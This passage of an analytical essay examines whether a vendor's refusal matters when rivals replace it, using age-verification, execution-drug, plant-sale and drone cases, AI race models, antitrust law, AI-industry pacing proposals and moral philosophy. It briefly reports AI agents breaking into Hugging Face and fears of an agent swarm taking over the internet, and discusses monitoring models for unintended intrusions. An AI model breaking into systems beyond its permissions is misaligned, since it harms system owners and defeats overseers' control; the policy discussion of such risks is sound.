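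### Pornography sites and age checks

In January 2023 Louisiana began requiring pornography sites to check that visitors were adults, and 24 other states have since passed similar laws. Pornhub, the most visited site, complied in Louisiana. Its Canadian owner, Aylo, said traffic there fell by about 80 per cent afterwards, according to Louisville Public Media's *Kentuckians to lose access to Pornhub in less than a month* (2024). In almost every other state with such a law, Pornhub blocked all visitors. Its largest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, which share a Czech owner, ignored the laws and stayed open.

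Aylo uses the ceding argument against laws of this kind. When it left France in June 2025, it said the French law was sending people to thousands of sites that don't check the ages of the people in their videos. Its statement is in documents from eSafety (2025), Australia's online safety regulator.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, tested the claim with Google search data from US states. They used states without an age-verification law to estimate how searches in the other states would have developed without one, a method called synthetic control. Over the three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51 per cent below the estimate, while searches for XVideos were 48.1 per cent above it. Searches for VPNs, which disguise a user's location, were 23.6 per cent above the estimate. They repeated the analysis hundreds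 of times with different dates and methods, and at least 98 per cent of the results for each site showed a change in the same direction.

XVideos's gain in searches was less than a third of Pornhub's loss. Pornhub started with about three times as many searches, so its 51 per cent fall was much larger in absolute terms than XVideos's 48 per cent rise. If Pornhub had 300 searches and XVideos had 100, Pornhub lost 153 and XVideos gained 48. That fraction isn't the replacement rate, the share of a departing vendor's supply that rivals make up, because the two sites account for only about 40 per cent of the market and many people visit a site without searching for it. Someone whose VPN places them in another state also disappears from their own state's figures.

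Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, come much closer to a replacement rate. They had browsing records from about 550,000 phones and computers whose owners had agreed to tracking, and they knew where each device was even if its owner used a VPN. They compared devices in states where Pornhub had blocked access with devices in states where it hadn't. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 largest sites before a block, the result one to two months later was as follows:

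| What happened to the time | Hours |
|---|---|
| Already on sites that ignored the law | 50 |
| Stayed on restricted sites, mostly through VPNs | 30 |
| Moved to sites that ignored the law | 10 |
| No longer spent on these sites | 10 |

The restricted sites therefore lost 20 hours and their rivals gained 10, a replacement rate of about one half. At that rate, withdrawal increases harm only if an hour on a rival site does more than twice as much harm as an hour on Pornhub. The rate is surprisingly low for a free product with a close substitute one click away. The most determined users probably got a VPN and stayed, so those who left cared least about access.

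The study covers only adults, although the laws are meant to protect children, and it misses private browsing. Its indirect evidence on children conflicts. People aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, which suggests that teenagers would also cut back less, but computers in homes with children showed a larger drop than those in homes without.

Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift to obscure sites, contrary to Aylo's warning. An earlier episode fits the warning better. In December 2020, after The New York Times reported allegations that Pornhub hosted videos of people who had not consented, the site removed all unverified videos, about 80 per cent of its library. Madio, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) found in *Asymmetric Content Moderation in Search Markets* that Pornhub's traffic fell by 41 per cent within a month. Over six months, visits rose by 55 per cent at small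 fringe sites and by 10 per cent at Pornhub's mainstream competitors. The two groups started with different numbers of visits, so these percentages don't show which group gained more. In slides on the study, Madio and colleagues describe the fringe sites as mostly infringing copyright and often malicious.

The results probably differed because Pornhub withheld all its videos in the blocked states but removed only some of them in 2020. People in the blocked states could find similar videos on another large site, while people looking for the removed videos had more reason to try sites that didn't moderate. Similarly, an AI company that leaves a market sends most of its customers to the next big vendor, but one that refuses a single harmful use may send the customers who want it to vendors that specialize in it.

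The evidence from Britain is less certain. The regulator Ofcom says the country's ten most visited pornography sites have complied with its 2025 age-check rules, so the obvious substitutes for Pornhub also require proof of age. Pornhub says its British traffic fell by 77 per cent. *Pornhub shuts off access to new UK users, citing age verification constraints* (Ralphs, 2026) cites an online poll in which 45 per cent of respondents had used non-compliant sites to avoid sharing personal information. Aylo's owners showed at a press conference that six of ten results on the first page of a Google search had no age check (Biometric Update, *Aylo says OSA makes business impossible*). Such sites are therefore easy to find, but the search results don't show how much of Pornhub's lost traffic went to them.

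### Execution drugs

For decades American prisons began most lethal injections with the anaesthetic sodium thiopental. In January 2011 its only American manufacturer, Hospira, stopped making it. Prisons turned to pentobarbital, but the Danish company Lundbeck restricted sales of that drug the same year, and the European Union put controls on exports. Pfizer tightened its own ban on sales for executions in 2016.

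| Year | Executions | Year | Executions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 46 | 2018 | 25 |
| 2011 | 43 | 2019 | 22 |
| 2012 | 43 | 2020 | 17 |
| 2013 | 39 | 2021 | 11 |
| 2014 | 35 | 2022 | 18 |
| 2015 | 28 | 2023 | 24 |
| 2016 | 20 | 2024 | 25 |
| 2017 | 23 | 2025 | 47 |

Executions fell by more than half between 2010 and 2016, but they had been falling since 1999, when there were 98. The annual total dropped by almost five a year before manufacturers refused to supply execution drugs, and by just over four a year in the six years after. Courts were also imposing fewer death sentences, and the pandemic accounts for part of the low in 2020 and 2021. The drug shortage did stop some executions. Ohio has carried out none since 2018, and its governor has repeatedly postponed them because manufacturers won't supply the drugs.

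By 2025 the refusals were no longer holding down the national total of executions. Axios' *America is seeing an uptick in executions* (2026) reports that 19 of that year's 47 executions took place in Florida, where the governor alone signs death warrants. The head of the Death Penalty Information Center attributes the increase to encouragement from the Trump administration. The pace has since slowed, with 16 executions by the middle of 2026 compared with 25 by the same point in 2025, according to the center's *DPI’s 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

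States found substitutes. Some bought from compounding pharmacies, whose made-to-order drugs don't go through federal approval. Others switched to midazolam, a sedative that many doctors consider unsuitable as an anaesthetic. Alabama began using nitrogen gas in 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad in 2025. Many states also made their suppliers' identities secret. The Intercept (2025) reports that Alabama has never released its full protocol or openly answered questions about where it gets its execution materials.

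Some executions using the new methods went badly. In 2014 Clayton Lockett took 43 minutes to die in Oklahoma and Joseph Wood took nearly two hours in Arizona, both after injections that included midazolam. The Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI Year End Report 2025* (2025) records that Anthony Boyd's execution with nitrogen in Alabama in October 2025 lasted nearly 40 minutes. A witness said he gasped for breath more than 225 times, while the state's prison commissioner said the execution had followed the protocol.

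It is harder to show that botched executions became more common. The political scientist Austin Sarat judged that about 7 per cent of lethal injections went wrong up to 2010, before the refusals began. The Death Penalty Information Center counted seven visibly problematic execution attempts out of 20 in 2022. But that count covers a single year and uses different criteria, and in several of those cases staff had trouble finding a vein, which would have happened with any manufacturer's drug.

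The refusals may have reduced the number of executions for a time while making each one worse. At Sarat's rate, about three of the 46 executions in 2010 would have been botched. With 20 executions, as in 2016, more than 16 per cent would have to be botched for that number to rise. Someone who accepts the death penalty might care only about the number of botched executions, but anyone who regards every execution as a harm would also count the 26 that did not take place, to the extent that the refusals prevented them.

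### Polluting plants

Companies under pressure over pollution can close a plant, clean it up or sell it. In *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025) used data from the Environmental Protection Agency to track polluting plants after American companies sold them (Gies College of Business, 2025).

The buyers faced weaker environmental pressure than the sellers and tended to be private companies without environmental ratings. Many already had supply-chain links or joint ventures with the seller, so the seller could keep doing business with a plant it no longer owned. Pollution did not decline after the sales. An earlier version of the paper by Duchin and colleagues also reported that pollution per employee rose, but the published abstract leaves this out.

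These results are stronger evidence that leaving is futile than that it makes things worse. When a plant is sold, its machines stay, so the new owner replaces the old one's output almost automatically. Google's departure from Project Maven was somewhat similar, because the Pentagon kept the company's algorithms and paid someone else to maintain them. An AI company that sells a model or transfers a team to a less careful firm should expect the same result, whereas one that shuts its model down at least makes the customer find another.

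A sale could have done harm even if pollution didn't change, because the original owner might have given in to pressure and cleaned up the plant. Comparing the plant before and after its sale can't show whether that would have happened. The researchers would need to compare it with a similar plant whose owner faced the same pressure but didn't sell. Even that comparison could be biased, because the owners who sold may have been the least willing to pay for improvements.

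The sellers still gained a better reputation. They promoted their sustainability policies in calls with investors, received higher environmental and social ratings and paid less to comply with regulations. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Duchin and colleagues conclude that rating agencies, regulators and investors don't recognise that these sales leave pollution unchanged. Most of the effects appeared only for polluting plants, which suggests that they result from environmental pressure rather than something common to all plant sales. If outsiders reward a company for leaving without checking what happened next, they remove some of the pressure that might have led to a real improvement.

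### Armed drones

The US government, not the manufacturers, made the important refusals in the drone market. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement among exporting countries, members should refuse nearly all sales of drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The United States applied this rule to the Reaper, its main armed drone, and for years Britain was the only foreign customer for the armed version. China is not a member, and its companies sold armed drones to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Iraq, Egypt, Nigeria and other countries.

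Some of these sales clearly replaced American ones. Jordan and the Emirates both sought American drones, failed to get armed ones and bought Chinese models. Jordan was trying to sell its Chinese drones by 2019, so they may have been a poor substitute. Other sales would probably have happened anyway. Chinese drones cost a fraction of the Reaper's price, and a buyer such as Nigeria might have chosen them even if the United States had approved every request. Governments rarely publish the requests they refuse, so nobody can say accurately how many of China's sales belong in each group.

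The distinction matters a great deal to the argument. Suppose China sells 100 drones, 30 of them to countries that the United States turned down, and the buyers of ten of those 30 could not have afforded American drones anyway. The refusals then account for 20 Chinese sales, although someone arguing for looser rules could cite all 100.

American officials used China's growing drone sales to argue for looser export rules. In 2018 the Trump administration let manufacturers sell drones directly to foreign governments, and in 2020 it eased restrictions on drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour. It loosened the rules again in 2025. Since 2018, Taiwan and India have agreed to buy large American drones, but neither would have bought armed drones from China, so these sales took no business from a less careful seller. They may still have been good policy for other reasons.

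American arms sales come with conditions on use and some monitoring, which Chinese sales largely lack. It is doubtful that these conditions do much to protect civilians, since Saudi Arabia killed many civilians in Yemen with American aircraft and bombs bought under similar terms.

A refusal can also create a new competitor. Turkey wanted armed American drones and could not get them, so it developed its own. Its Bayraktar TB2 carries far less than 500 kilograms, so the strictest export rule does not cover it, and Turkey has sold it to dozens of countries. Developing the drones took years, but it added a permanent supplier to the market.

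### What carries over to AI

Casual users who lose access to a consumer AI tool may stop looking as readily as many of Pornhub's visitors did, even when a free alternative exists. A government that badly wants something behaves more like the states that kept looking for execution drugs. A replacement rate measured among casual users would therefore be a poor guide to what an army will do.

Entry costs vary as much within AI as across these industries. A small team can start a voice-cloning service, much as a pharmacy can mix a drug. A new frontier developer needs billions of dollars and probably several years, as Turkey's drone makers did. If a frontier company leaves a market, any quick replacement will therefore be another existing frontier company.

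A lack of data may be the biggest obstacle to measuring what happens after a supplier leaves. Researchers could track Pornhub's visitors and the sold plants because someone was already recording browsing and pollution. Military AI contracts are more like execution drugs, since the public learns that a replacement exists but little about its quality. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer may leave no record, so the replacement rate could look lower than it is.

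AI also differs from all four industries in ways that limit the comparison. A drone manufacturer has to build each extra aircraft, whereas an AI company with spare computing power can serve a rival's former customers by running more copies of a model it already has. An AI company that leaves a market could therefore be replaced faster than the drug and drone suppliers were. Rivals' models also change every few months, so a difference in safeguards may disappear or grow before anyone measures it.

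The comparison is weakest for the decision to build frontier models at all, because a careful AI developer may speed up its rivals, while Pornhub's presence in a state does not make XVideos more dangerous. A replacement rate does not account for that effect.

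## Joint refusals and laws that bind every vendor

If one company's exit has no effect because rivals take its place, the obvious remedy is to bind the rivals too. The companies can promise one another to hold back, or a government can require them all to. Whether a promise lasts depends on what each company would gain by breaking it.

### Why each company prefers to sell

Suppose companies A and B could both sell a dangerous product. Each scores the possible outcomes by how much it likes them, counting money, reputation and whatever concern it has for the public. In the table, A's score comes first.

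| | B holds back | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A sells | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A scores 4 by selling and 3 by holding back. If B sells, A scores 1 by selling and 0 by holding back. A does better by selling in either case, and so does B. Both therefore sell and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back. Amodei compares the AI industry to this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma. Joe Benton, who left an Anthropic safety team, wrote in September 2026 that many safety researchers feel their companies are caught in such a trap: "either they stop and other, less conscientious people take their place", or they carry on and may take part in enormous harm (Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026)).

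Companies usually face the choice more than once, which can make restraint worthwhile. Suppose each company holds back until the other sells, and from then on sells in every round. Breaking the agreement gains a company 1 straight away and costs it 2 in each later round. If it values each round at a fraction $\delta$ of the one before, it does better to keep the agreement when

$$\frac{2\delta}{1-\delta} \geq 1,$$

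which means that $\delta$ must be at least one third.

That threshold is low, but it assumes that each company notices at once when the other sells. If a company can sell secretly for $k$ rounds, the condition becomes $\delta^k \geq 1/3$. With $\delta$ at 0.9, the agreement survives if cheating goes undetected for ten rounds, but not eleven. Faster verification therefore makes an agreement stronger. A company that expects the first firm with very powerful AI to win everything has a low $\delta$, because it doesn't expect later rounds in which anyone could punish it.

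Penalties can work even if the companies meet only once. A fine of more than 1 makes holding back the better choice whatever the other company does. If the regulator catches only a quarter of sellers, the fine has to be more than 4. A powerful customer can also use penalties to push companies to sell. If the Pentagon's retaliation lowers the score of each company that refuses by 2.5, two companies that refuse together score 0.5 each and would both be better off selling.

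In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield list five factors that make AI companies more likely to cooperate. One is trust that the others will cooperate too. The other four each change a number in the table. Companies are more likely to hold back if they gain more by holding back together (the 3), lose less by holding back alone (the 0), gain less by selling alone (the 4), or suffer more when everyone sells (the 1). If the 4 falls to 2, each company will want to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

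### Races to build AI first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a winner-takes-all race between $n$ teams. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and each team chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. A high $\mu$ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Enmity, $e$, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

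Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it. But it had a $1/n$ chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster for nothing. The two effects balance at

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

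or at full safety if this comes to more than 1.

The formulas for all three of the model's information settings give these risks of disaster when $\mu$ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

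More teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Extra teams then make it more likely that the winner is a strong team that doesn't need to cut corners.

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information about capabilities raises the risk. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take chances. But teams in the model cannot check one another's safety, as they would need to under an agreement to hold back. The model supports the worry that a new frontier company makes a race more dangerous. But because every team in it has the same attitude to risk, it cannot be used to judge whether an unusually careful newcomer would offset that danger.

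The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a newer two-player model from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In this model, losing control of AI can harm a player more than winning would benefit them. The outcome also depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains, and how sure the players are that there is a prize. Both players may pause, both may race, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up. It is also possible that both prefer to pause but each fears that the other won't.

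According to the columnist, Amodei's call for the industry to slow down assumes that China, the laggard, would keep racing while the United States held back. In the model, the laggard stops racing when it grows more afraid of a catastrophe, and having fewer chips does not make it stop. If that is right, sharing evidence of danger with China could do more to bring about an agreement than export controls. But even without an agreement, the controls may extend American companies' lead and give them more time to be careful.

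### When competition law forbids a joint promise

A few companies can reach and keep an agreement more easily than many. If each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its promise, three companies will all keep it 73 per cent of the time, but ten will do so only 35 per cent of the time. Frontier AI is highly concentrated, which helps. But a price-fixing cartel is also an agreement among a few sellers to escape a prisoner's dilemma, and competition law exists partly to prevent such agreements.

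Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute on such agreements, prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat price fixing and bare agreements to produce less as illegal per se, whatever their purpose. Courts judge other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A joint promise to slow down could be treated as illegal per se.

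Good intentions have not helped much in past antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies that want to slow down together would make a similar argument.

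A group boycott is an agreement among competitors not to deal with someone. Courts usually hold it illegal per se when the competitors want better prices for themselves, or when firms with market power cut a rival off from something it needs. They judge many other boycotts by the rule of reason. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to take new cases defending poor people until the city paid them more. AI companies that jointly insisted on limits to surveillance would have a better case, since they would not be asking for money, but they would still be competing sellers pressuring a government customer.

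Companies can cooperate in ways that carry less antitrust risk. They may generally lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors. They could also jointly fund safety research while each sets its own timetable, which Holland & Knight think a court would view very differently from a promise to slow down. But funding research this way would not slow the race. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act softens the antitrust rules for joint research but gives only partial protection. Holland & Knight therefore recommend involving the government and perhaps asking Congress for a new exemption. Amodei has suggested government mediation or antitrust waivers.

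### Calls for a joint refusal to the Pentagon

In February 2026, the Pentagon gave Anthropic until the 27th to drop its limits. Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* urged Anthropic's rivals OpenAI, Google and xAI to reject the Pentagon's terms together. It argued that the companies had leverage if they acted collectively, because so few frontier models existed. xAI had reportedly already signed by 25 February.

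Employees of Google and OpenAI made a similar appeal in a joint open letter, asking their leaders to stand by the same two limits as Anthropic. The letter did not bind the companies, which faced no formal penalty for ignoring it. OpenAI announced its own agreement on the day of the deadline, and Google later accepted "all lawful uses".

A letter signed by staff at rival companies can reduce each company's fear that the other will give in, because it shows managers that their rival's staff would object too. It does little to reduce what a company gains by selling when the others refuse, and xAI had already decided to sell. If Google and OpenAI had both refused, Anthropic might still have kept its exceptions, though the Pentagon could also have threatened three companies instead of one.

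### Amodei's three steps

The most detailed plan for a joint slowdown came from Anthropic's chief executive. An initiative called Pacing the Frontier had named the idea in July, and Amodei (2026) took it up on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted a slowdown because AI had begun to help build its own successors, which could make progress too fast to control, and because OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face. He thought that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet. He didn't want companies to stop training models, but he believed an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

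The first of his three steps needs no agreement. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, including desks, badges and laptops. The evaluators would check that the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Bank regulators similarly place supervisors inside some banks.

OpenAI's Altman promised the same within hours, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Anthropic and OpenAI made their promises voluntarily, and the only penalty for breaking them is embarrassment. By November Anthropic had begun working with evaluators. Mowshowitz praises both companies for letting evaluators in but says neither has given them the full access it promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Evaluators with only partial access can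 miss cheating, which they must catch for an agreement to work.

Amodei's other two steps do not bind anyone yet. In the second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. They might cap the computing power used in training or restrict the use of AI to improve AI. They could also set checkpoints, such as requiring a model that can break into software at a certain rate to pass particular safety tests before its developer goes further. Amodei concedes that some of this is "legally challenging" and needs government support. He also wants companies to start setting standards before any law passes, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

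In the third step, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The New Indian Express columnist points out that the more ambitious agreements would be hard to verify. The 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, because other countries could not reliably detect underground tests from a distance. Governments can count missiles by satellite, but a data centre training a better model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators embedded in a company could tell the difference, but only if the company admits them.

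### The White House accord

On 29 September six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft, Palantir and the chip company AMD attended but did not sign.

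The signatories agreed to monitor what their models can do, including whether the models break into systems unintentionally. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent committee of the board oversees both. No law enforces the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

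The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can presumably choose its own. The signatories are to meet regularly to work out standards, which the government could later turn into law. The accord covers how companies supervise their models, but not how fast they build them or whom they sell them to, so a company could comply with every term and still take over a market that a more careful rival had left.

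The chemical industry's experience suggests that promises without penalties can work poorly. In 1984 a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American industry's trade association then adopted Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that its members had to accept. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that chemical companies that polluted more were more likely to belong, and that members then improved more slowly than non-members. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) estimated that the program raised pollution at members' plants by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants owned by non-members.

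Dirty companies may have joined Responsible Care to benefit from the reputation of cleaner ones, knowing that nobody would punish them for falling short. Unlike Responsible Care, the accord has outside auditors from the start. But a critical audit helps only if someone acts on it, and the accord leaves that to the company's own board.

American nuclear power companies did better. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up an institute to inspect and grade their plants. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credits it with real improvements in safety. Executives saw how their plants compared with others, and the institute was backed by a federal regulator that could close a plant. The companies also knew that another accident anywhere could ruin them all. AI companies have a similar reason to care about one another's safety, as Anthropic told its investors, but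 they have no comparable regulator.

### A law for every developer

Amodei welcomed the accord, then in November proposed a federal law that would go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes its five parts. Companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, and they would have to meet safety thresholds before making models more capable.

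Such a law would also bind companies that never signed anything. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, Amodei argues that a single company backing out of its voluntary promises is enough to endanger the public. A law would remove most of the antitrust problem too, because companies can each obey a statute without making an agreement with one another.

InfoCom also reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day waiting period of its own, roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants the law to require. The difference gives a rough idea of how much more restraint Anthropic would accept if its rivals had to accept it too.

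A law can sometimes restrict the buyer instead of the vendors. When cities banned police facial recognition, no rival vendor could step in to supply it. Laws against fake intimate images, however, have to catch anonymous sellers abroad. An American law on frontier models would partly share this problem, since it could not bind Chinese developers. Trump has cited the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules. Amodei would instead block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off its remote access to data centres and protect American models from theft. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is already large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

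Federal legislation has largely stalled. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that this could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, though the White House may resist. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says that Amodei's proposals have been received coldly outside Anthropic. Some critics want much more regulation, including Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, who have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

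### Whether the companies want strong rules

Opponents of regulation say the companies want rules to keep out competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only large, established companies could afford to comply, and that start-ups and open-source developers would suffer. The worry is reasonable, because the cost of an audit doesn't shrink with the size of the company. If complying cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1 per cent of its revenue on it, but a start-up might have to close. A law could avoid much of this by applying only to developers that spend above a certain amount on training. Amodei says he has frontier companies in mind, but the effect on competition would depend on where Congress set the threshold.

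Yew and Judge's *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) makes nearly the opposite charge, that companies use safety work to steer governments away from binding rules. In 2024, when California was considering a safety bill for frontier models, Amodei wrote that the immaturity of AI testing was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". A year earlier, OpenAI had urged the US government to focus on improving such tests. Yew and Judge argue that this kind of advice makes the industry the authority on what counts as safe and favours voluntary promises over legal duties. They don't claim the safety techniques fail, so a company could sincerely believe in its tests and still use them to delay a law.

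Anthropic's defenders can reply that its advice changed because AI changed. Amodei writes that slowing down in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, since the models of the time were too weak to show the dangers that matter now. After California amended its bill in 2024, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed an attempt to block state regulation of AI with no federal law to replace it. He now wants states to remain free to go further than Congress, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even when they follow the rules.

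Mowshowitz supports both positions but doubts that the required risk assessments would be effective. He says that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's current AI safety law and kept another as its real policy, and that any company could game a reporting rule. The paperwork could then be expensive for a start-up and easy for a large company to satisfy, which are the two faults that critics fear. Of Amodei's five proposals, the waiting period would be one of the hardest to satisfy with paperwork alone. It would most burden companies that rely heavily on their own models for research, including Anthropic, so lobbying hard for it would be better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than supporting audits that the company already arranges for itself.

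## Whether "someone else would do it" is a justification

Until a law binds every vendor, each must decide for itself whether to sell, and sometimes the facts will favour selling. Suppose a police force that jails peaceful critics as well as criminals wants a facial recognition system. With a careful vendor's product, the force would make 60 wrongful arrests a year, some because of false matches and some because it wants to silence people. If that vendor refuses, a rival will certainly sell the force a product that leads to 100. Every factual premise of the ceding argument then holds, and selling prevents 40 wrongful arrests a year. Whether that makes selling right is a moral question.

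### George and the keener chemist

Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist offers to get him one in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he applies the ceding argument to this one job. He says that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George declines, the job will go to a man with no such scruples who would probably push the research faster. He wants George hired partly because the other man's zeal alarms him.

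Utilitarians judge an act by how much happiness it produces overall, so they would tell George to accept the job. Williams thinks this answer is wrong because it makes George as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, whereas most people believe that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. George may also have built his life around opposing these weapons. If he must give up that commitment whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce more happiness, his actions no longer come from his own convictions, which Williams calls an attack on his integrity.

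Williams doesn't think integrity should always take priority. In his other example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if a visitor called Jim kills one. Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should do it, but denies that this is obvious. So "someone else would do it" can justify a terrible act, at least when the people it would save are present and begging for it.

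A company cannot use George's defence as easily, because it has no life to build around a commitment and its leaders can rewrite its principles, as Google's did in 2025. Its employees are in George's position, as were those who resigned from Google over Project Maven. Williams's argument therefore supports an engineer's refusal to work on the police contract more strongly than it supports the company's turning the contract down.

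In another respect, a company has more reason to refuse than George does, because it may set a bad precedent. Williams dismisses that worry for George because he is too obscure, but if a well-known vendor sells to the abusive force with strict limits, other vendors may copy the sale and leave out the limits.

### Glover's bandits

Jonathan Glover discussed the same excuse in his 1975 essay "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" (published in Polish as Glover, 2003). His examples include a scientist who works on chemical weapons and Britain's arms sales to South Africa. He notes that if the excuse always worked, it would also justify working as a hired killer or torturer, since someone else can always be found for those jobs.

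Glover separates the claim that an act makes little difference from the claim that it makes none. He answers the first with a story about 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's meal, a bowl of 100 beans. The bandits then begin to have scruples, so in the next raid each takes a single bean from each of the 100 bowls. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, and the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", in the English wording of Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013). But the villagers are as hungry as they were after the first raid.

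Glover concludes that when harm comes in degrees, each person has done a fraction of it, even if nobody could detect that fraction. In his example of bandits stealing lunches, each bandit took 100 beans, or one lunch. By the same reasoning, if ten companies supply the police force with cameras, storage, software and so on, and all contribute equally to 100 wrongful arrests, each has contributed the equivalent of ten.

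This doesn't answer a vendor whose rival is ready to sell the same system. The force gets a system either way, so the vendor is more like a voter whose candidate will win by thousands of votes. Glover is a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, and he accepts that an act that changes nothing isn't wrong because of its results. He therefore looks for results that the excuse leaves out.

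A scientist who declines the weapons job can do more useful work, which the person who takes the job in his place probably would not have done. By refusing on principle, he also makes weapons work a little less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. One refusal can also lead to others in what Glover calls a spiral, just as people who sell a falling currency persuade others to sell. If the scientist takes the job and secretly works slowly, he has to lie all the time and may find it hard to stay honest in the rest of his life.

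Glover admits that these effects won't always be enough. An unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects may do no good by refusing. Likewise, a famous vendor has more reason than an unknown one to turn the police force down, because more people will notice, yet the companies that make the ceding argument in public tend to be famous.

### Harm that vendors do together

A vendor that makes a sale may share responsibility for what happens even if refusing would have had no side effects. Parfit (1984) argued that an act which harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. If two men shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, each can truthfully say that he made no difference, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong.

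If two vendors are each willing to sell to the police when the other refuses, each can say that its own refusal would be pointless. But if both refused, there would be no system and no arrests from it. This gives them a strong reason to seek a joint refusal or a law, but it is less help to a vendor that has tried both and failed. If the rival will sell regardless, the vendor has to choose between selling, which leads to 60 wrongful arrests, and refusing, which leads to 100. Parfit's point doesn't make the second outcome better.

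But vendors are seldom so certain. Kagan (2011) discusses cases in which many people together cause a bad result though no one person seems to affect it, and argues that each person should count even a small chance of changing the outcome. Suppose only one other company could supply the force, and there is an even chance that it would decline. Refusal then leads to 50 wrongful arrests on average, which is better than 60. If four other companies could supply it, each with an even chance of declining, the average is about 94. A vendor that says "someone else would" should therefore be able to say how many others there are and how likely each is to sell.

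### How complicit is a vendor that sets limits?

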